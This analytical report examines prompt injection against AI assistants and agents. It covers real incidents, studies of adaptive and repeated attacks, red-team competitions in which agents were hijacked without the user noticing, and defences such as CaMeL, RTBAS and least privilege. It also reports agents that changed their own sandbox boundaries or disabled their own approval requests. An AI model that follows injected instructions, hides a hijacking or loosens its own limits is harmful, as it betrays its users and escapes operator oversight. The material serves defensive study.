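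Finally, the products changed, and an attack can persist in memory or spread through connections only if the assistant has them. Seven of the cases in the last period involve coding assistants, and none of the earlier ones do. Attacks on browsers and search assistants are the one large category with cases in all three periods. Their average number of stages rose from 3 to 3.5 and then stayed there, though this comparison includes only eight cases.

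Brodt and colleagues link the wider range of targets and harms to products' growing permissions. This explanation is more useful to an operator than one based on attackers' increasing skill, because an operator can switch off memory or remove a connection. The 36 cases are good evidence that attacks with four or five stages can work against commercial products, but weak evidence that attacks in general have been getting longer since 2024.

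### Real attacks and real losses

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. Such tools could make attacks cheaper and more frequent, but their development does not show how many agents have been attacked or how many attacks succeeded.

Counts of detected attempts can show that a technique is in use outside laboratories. Microsoft's count of attempts to plant memories in assistants does this, but it does not show how many of the memories changed an assistant's later answers or whether anyone lost money as a result.

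Larger counts, taken from automatic detectors, need more caution. Suppose that, in a hypothetical system, 100 of every million messages are hostile, and a detector catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. It will raise about 10,090 alerts, of which only 90 are genuine. The same problem arises whenever attacks are rare. Many such counts also come from companies that sell the detectors and benefit from reporting large numbers. Readers need not dismiss these figures, but they should look for the total number of messages checked and the share of alerts that a person confirmed.

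A genuine alert also does not mean the attack caused harm. The system may never have retrieved the hostile text, the model may have ignored it, or the agent may have lacked the permission needed to act on it. A detector at the point of entry records only the first step of a multi-step attack, so its count doesn't measure how many attacks went further.

Confirmed losses are much harder to find. The clearest case in the collection by Brodt and colleagues is Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024, a player persuaded it to hand over about $47,000 on the 482nd attempt. But this was not an ordinary theft, because Freysa was a public game in which players paid for each message and the winner could keep the money. Brodt and colleagues also link a documented cryptocurrency theft to the manipulation of ChatGPT's search tool through hidden text. The Freysa attack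 had three stages and the ChatGPT attack had two, so the cases in which money was reportedly lost are among the shortest in the collection.

Another of the paper's examples shows how uncertain such reports can be. Brodt and colleagues use the theft of about 55 ether, a cryptocurrency, from the trading agent aixbt to illustrate the financial harm that promptware can cause. According to one of the two news headlines they cite, somebody "scammed" the agent into sending the money. According to the other, a hacker had gained unauthorised access to its dashboard, in which case the thief may not have needed to deceive the model.

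The compromises of Cline and LiteLLM in 2026 are better documented, and both involved several steps. Prompt injection may have contributed to the Cline compromise, but none of the reported steps in the LiteLLM compromise required fooling a model. An operator who prepared only for hostile prompts would therefore have been unprepared for the LiteLLM attack.

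## Why layered safeguards can fail together and which defences limit damage

Operators usually defend against multi-step attacks by layering safeguards, so that an attack that gets past one may still fail at the next. Each added safeguard helps to the extent that it catches attacks the others miss.

### Three filters with one blind spot

Suppose an operator runs three filters, each of which misses 10% of the attacks in a test. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If the filters all miss the same attacks, 100 in a thousand get through, and the second and third filters stop no additional attacks. Each filter misses 10% in both cases, so the operator can't tell which case applies by testing the filters separately.

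A small overlap in what filters miss can greatly increase the share of attacks that get past all of them. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of the attacks in a test, and all three always miss one particular kind, which makes up 1% of the test. If they miss the other attacks independently, about 1.1% of attacks get past all three, roughly eleven times the 0.1% expected if every miss were independent. Adding more filters that also miss this kind of attack can't bring the figure below 1%.

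Even the 10% upper limit holds only if the attacker sends the same mix of attacks as the tester. An attacker who discovers the kind that every filter misses will send only that kind, and all of it will get through.

An operator can make safeguards less likely to fail together by choosing ones that work in different ways. Two classifiers that both assess a message's wording may well miss the same politely worded harmful request. A rule that lets an assistant email only the employee's manager does not depend on wording, so a well-written message is no more likely to get past it.

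### Many attempts at the same target

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. After 500 attempts it is above 99%. A defence that stops 99% of attacks therefore gives little protection against someone who can send hundreds of them at almost no cost.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts, while an operator who blocks a sender after a few suspicious messages may stop the attack early. The 1% may also be an average over very different targets. If an attack always works on one assistant in 100 and never on the others, repeating it against a single assistant doesn't raise the attacker's chance above 1%.

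Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested defences against a persistent attacker. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt containing three secrets, with the model's built-in safety filters turned off. An attacking program that used the same model tried to extract the secrets. It made ten attempts per round, revising them based on the replies. Five defences that relied at least partly on a model's judgement, such as warnings in the prompt or a classifier for incoming messages, all broke when used alone. The weakest lasted 39 rounds and the strongest 277, or 2,770 attempts.

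Each of these five defences leaked almost nothing for a long time and then nearly everything in a single round. None had failed completely after 25 rounds, so a tester who stopped there would have been far too optimistic about all of them.

With the defences combined and no filter on the answers, the system leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attempts, but the worst leak scored too low to have included even one secret. This was a single run, and a longer one might have ended differently, but it is evidence that several breakable defences together can resist attack much longer than any one of them.

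Deep and colleagues put more emphasis on an output filter, ordinary code that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt. They report no leaks in 15,000 attempts. (Their design of six runs of 5,000 attempts implies 30,000, so the lower figure may refer to each of the two configurations that had the filter.) This perfect score was close to guaranteed, because the scoring program also counted a leak only when an answer contained text from the system prompt. If the model had revealed a secret in an altered form, the filter would have let it through and the scoring program would not have counted it.

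The filter does have the advantage that it blocks exact copies of a secret no matter what an attacker argues. The paper recommends verifying such filters with the product of Swept AI, the company where most of the paper's authors work. It also advises keeping secrets out of prompts where possible, which is simpler, costs nothing and would make the filter less important.

### Attacks tuned to the defence

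A defence can do well against old attacks simply because its designers knew about them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Spotlighting, the marking technique that Microsoft uses, was one of the 12. The researchers tested it on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks with hostile text planted in the tools' results. As few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded, but more than 95% of the tuned ones did. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Tuned attacks got past three of four detectors more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.

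The detectors show how different filters can miss the same attacks. Three of the four were small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks, and the fourth was a proprietary Google product. Many of the successful messages read like routine company procedure, much as EchoLeak's email read like ordinary office mail. An agent may follow such a message for the same reason that a detector passes it.

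Nasr and colleagues conclude that adding more detectors does not solve the problem, and report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined. They give less evidence for this than for their main result, because they evaluated each of the 12 defences in isolation. Their conclusion is compatible with what Deep and colleagues found, since layers can delay an attacker for a long time without stopping one who has enough attempts.

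More than 500 people took part in an online competition against some of the defences. Together, they succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. A company that tests its assistant only with automated tools may therefore miss attacks that a patient person would find.

These rates are best read as showing that an attacker with enough resources can break these defences. They do not predict how often real attacks succeed, because the researchers assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. When attacking detectors, they also used the detector's confidence score to improve each attempt. A thief who emails a company's assistant from outside normally has no such score and may never see a reply. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth using, because they stop careless and unsophisticated attackers.

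The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the weakness of language models.

### What public competitions add

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger public competition. Participants tried to make 22 AI agents break their operators' policies in 44 realistic scenarios, for example by revealing data without authorisation or making forbidden payments. More than 60,000 of about 1.8 million attacks succeeded. The paper nevertheless reports attack success rates close to 100% across models and scenarios.

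Only about 3.3% of individual attempts in the competition succeeded, but almost every policy eventually failed, usually within 10 to 100 attempts when the researchers reused the competition's best attacks. If attempts were independent, a 3.3% success rate would produce at least one success in 100 attempts about 97% of the time. This matches the later result partly by coincidence, because the 3.3% includes beginners' experiments and the later tests used attacks that had already worked. The failure rate over repeated attempts still matters more to an operator if attackers can keep trying.

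Dziemian (2026) describes a later competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which participants had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. This is harder because the agent's final answer must contain no sign of the harmful action. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

That last result is less informative than it may appear, because the average model faced about 21,000 attempts. Even a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each independent attempt would have had an 88% chance of failing at least once. The competition does show that attackers can hide a successful hijacking, so operators cannot rely on users to report one.

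Competition entries also differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why one agent resisted and another did not. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes an adaptive test that isolates individual variables, based on a study of 14 models. If an operator installs a new model and a new filter in the same week, this design helps show which one caused an improvement.

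### Training on the same attack thousands of times

Developers also train agents to resist the attacks that testers find, which is called adversarial training. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of attacks makes this training more effective, as would seem likely. It ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. PISmith's collection was also slightly larger for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

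The researchers trained each model on each collection in two ways. One taught the model to imitate correct behaviour. The other, reinforcement learning, rewarded it for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They then tried three new attacks on 40 different tasks. The table gives the number of tasks that the most successful attack hijacked and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when not under attack.

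| Model and training method | Hijacked, smaller collection | Hijacked, larger collection | Ordinary tasks completed, smaller collection | Ordinary tasks completed, larger collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 29.9% | 25.8% |
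| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 15.5% | 16.5% |

The larger collection produced a more vulnerable agent in three of the four comparisons, but two of those three differences were only one or two tasks. The third was eight tasks, and a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two agents were equally robust. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding attacks does not reliably improve training, but weaker evidence that it makes training worse.

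The team chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an untrained Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). So neither result means that training left the agents worse off than no training.

He and colleagues think the tools found a trick that worked, such as stating that the user's task was already finished, and then reused it with different wording. Both tools had incentives for variety, but these measured differences in text. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool could satisfy its incentive by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant sentences. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

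To test this explanation, the researchers had an LLM sort the attacks by strategy and rate from 0 to 1 how well each collection's strategies accounted for a set of unfamiliar attacks. Against Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection stopped improving at about 0.2, while a new tool rewarded for finding new strategies reached about 0.6. This supports the idea that the existing collections were repetitive. But because both were repetitive, repetition alone does not explain why PISmith's larger collection gave the worse result on Qwen3-4B.

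The share of ordinary tasks an agent completes matters as much as the number of times it is hijacked. An agent facing indirect prompt injection can't simply refuse, because the user still needs the rest of the email or document. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks and Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2%. Imitation training cut Llama's figure to about 16%, so its agents may have resisted attacks partly because they were less able to carry out any task.

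PIPETTE combines the new attack tool with training that has the agent check whether each action serves the user's request. Zorz reports that attackers with around 250 attempts per task broke at most 10% of the 40 tasks on any of the three models tested this way. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% for the original. The attack result is much better than Meta SecAlign's against tuned attacks, but the researchers tested their own defence on a small set of tasks. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in their designers' tests.

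### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures for that model. It resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, in which the hostile text comes from outside content. The model therefore failed nearly 300 times as often against indirect injections (2.87% compared with 0.01%). A single percentage cannot show how much an attacker would gain by trying repeatedly.

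Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026 that the company has since replaced, gives attack success rates by number of attempts. According to VentureBeat's summary, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

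These figures show that attempts can be far from independent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have given about a 79% chance of at least one success, and 200 would have made success virtually certain. Some cases must have been easy to break, and others must have withstood every attempt. Extrapolating from the single-attempt rate as if attempts were independent would have overestimated the attackers' success on the hardest cases.

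The test may also have been small. The two rates after 200 attempts exactly match 11 and 8 successes in 14 cases. If there were only 14 cases, the safeguards protected three more of them, and a different set of cases might have given a noticeably different result.

No attack succeeded with the safeguards on in Anthropic's later tests of Opus 5 in its Chrome extension, which suggests progress. However, those tests concern web content in a browser, and an average over individual attacks is not comparable with the share of cases that fail after 200 attempts.

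PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is a benchmark of attacks on agents that carry out long business tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. PromptArmor, an outside company, describes it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, earlier benchmarks recorded a success rate of zero for a model that attackers could break. PromptArmor has an interest in presenting its own attacks as the strongest, but the general point that benchmarks can miss working attacks agrees with the adaptive tests.

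### Limits that hold whatever the model believes

All these rates measure how often a model makes the wrong decision. An operator can also limit what happens after a wrong decision, using ordinary software that does not follow instructions in the hostile text. Four approaches are prominent, and they overlap a good deal.

**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, such as permission to email only the employee's manager. If the software that enforces this limit is correct, the limit holds whatever the model outputs. However, the agent can still misuse the permissions it has.

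Progent, a system described in 2025, checks every tool call against written rules, which can restrict both the tools an agent uses and the values it passes to them. Its developers reported that it reduced the success rate of the attacks in their tests to zero without making the agents less useful. But the tasks in those tests were known in advance, and suitable rules are much harder to write for an assistant that might receive any request. Employees will ask for exceptions to rules that are too strict, while rules that are too loose may permit everything an attack needs.

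Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and contributor to OWASP, has seen attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already contained the commands the attack needed (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Fogel has also seen cases in which an agent's output changed the boundaries of the sandbox meant to contain it, much as GitHub Copilot could turn off its own approval requests.

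**Separating control from untrusted data** goes further. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes a system called CaMeL, which uses two models. The first receives the user's request but none of the outside content, and writes a short program listing the steps to take. The second extracts information from the outside content but cannot call tools.

If an employee asks the assistant to email her manager a list of late suppliers, the first model writes a program that finds the suppliers' emails, uses the second model to read them and extract the delivery dates, selects the late suppliers and sends the list to the manager. An instruction in one of the emails to forward invoices might confuse the second model, but the program has no step for forwarding invoices and the second model cannot add one.

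The software that runs the program also records where each piece of information came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against the company's policies. This covers cases where a harmless step uses a harmful value, such as sending the report to an address taken from a supplier's email.

CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot determine which actions the system takes or send data anywhere the policies forbid. It does not guarantee that the text is true, so a supplier who writes that a late delivery arrived on time will still corrupt the report. CaMeL also works less well when the user wants outside text to determine the steps, as when she asks the assistant to follow the instructions in her manager's latest email. Someone has to write policies that are neither too loose nor so strict that the user must constantly approve exceptions.

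On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. This loss of seven percentage points is modest, and much smaller than Llama's loss in He and colleagues' imitation training. CaMeL was not among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. Its security comes from its design, so it depends less on attack tests than the security of those defences did, but mistakes in the software or the policies could still undermine it.

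**Tracking the flow of data** can also protect an agent that has a single model. The software labels information by source and restricts any action that untrusted information has influenced. The principle dates from the 1970s, when computer scientists developed rules to stop unreliable data from altering reliable data. It is hard to apply to a language model because anything in the context window might influence anything the model writes. If the software assumes that it does, a single email from a stranger makes all later actions untrusted, and the employee has to approve each one.

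RTBAS, another system from 2025, estimates which parts of the context an action depended on, so that it can ask the user less often. In the reported AgentDojo tests, it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the share of tasks completed under attack by only 2%. However, it makes these estimates partly by prompting a language model and partly from the model's internal activity. The software enforces its restrictions deterministically, but they rely on labels that come from these estimates. If an estimate is wrong, the software may treat an attacker's instruction as irrelevant to an action that the instruction caused.

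**Meta's Rule of Two**, which is based on Willison's lethal trifecta, allows an agent at most two of the three properties in any session that does not require human approval, as Fogel summarises it. It is a design rule, so it has no attack success rate of its own. Meta broadens the third property from communicating with outsiders to include changing things, such as deleting a file. An assistant that reads suppliers' emails, searches company files and sends messages has all three properties. Its operator would have to remove one or have a person approve the assistant's actions, and human approval has its own weaknesses.

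The rule is easy to apply at the design stage, and it would have flagged many of the agents that researchers have broken. However, Fogel notes that attacks have succeeded with only two of the properties present. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can change files may delete something important even if it has no access to private data.

Long-term memory creates another gap, because the rule applies to one session at a time. An agent might read a malicious web page in one session and save an instruction from it. In the next session, it might have access to private files and email but not the web. Each session counts as having only two of the properties unless the operator treats the agent's memory as untrusted content.

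Most of the measured results for these defences come from AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues criticise. Their criticism applies fully to any part of a defence that a model decides, such as a set of permissions that a model wrote for the task or RTBAS's estimate of what influenced an action, but it applies less to rules that block an action regardless of the attacker's wording.

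### Where to intervene

Security researchers disagree about whether to focus on stopping models from mixing instructions with data or on limiting the resulting damage. Those who favour the first approach can argue that every other measure is a workaround, because each new tool needs new rules and operators have to predict how an attacker might use it. Fogel calls prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem. A model that reliably separated instructions from data would protect every application built on it, including those whose developers know little about security.

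Others recommend assuming that injection will succeed and trying to block the later steps. Brodt and colleagues divide attacks into stages, and a defender who fails at the first stage can still prevent persistence, spread or theft. David C's advice to treat the model as an inherently confusable deputy implies the same approach. Fogel also recommends it for now, with credentials that expire quickly and monitoring that can stop an agent as fast as it can act.

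Hashemi Natanzi and Tang propose an architecture that combines deterministic controls with more robust models and monitoring. But they observe that individual defences rarely combine well, and they list the security of combinations as an open research problem. Recommending every available defence does not show an operator which ones to pay for.

The benefit of making an attack less likely to succeed depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose a better model cuts the success rate of an injection from 2% to 1%. This halves the risk from an attacker who has one chance, such as the sender of an email that the assistant will retrieve only once. But an attacker with 500 independent attempts still has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, down from almost 100%. A rule that prevents the assistant from emailing outsiders works equally well against both attackers, though it only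 protects against harm that requires such an email.

Better models are therefore most valuable where attempts take substantial resources or are easy to notice, and where the agent needs broad permissions to be useful. For irreversible actions, such as large payments, the operator should assume that an injection will eventually work. Most operators buy their models from someone else and cannot change how those models process text, but they can change the agent's permissions today.

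A fundamental repair would also stop somewhat fewer attacks than the argument for it implies. It would not have helped against the forged click in Claude for Chrome or the stolen key at LiteLLM, where the attacker did not need to confuse a model. It would not stop all of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested either, because some planted a false statement, such as a wrong refund amount, and gave no instruction. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would correctly classify the statement as data, but might still treat it as true.

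Restricting the agent's actions does not solve this either if paying refunds is its job. Protection has to come from checking the fact against a source the attacker cannot alter. For refunds, ordinary software can reject any payment that differs from the platform's record. If a supplier's email gives a new bank account, someone at the company should call the supplier on a number already on file.
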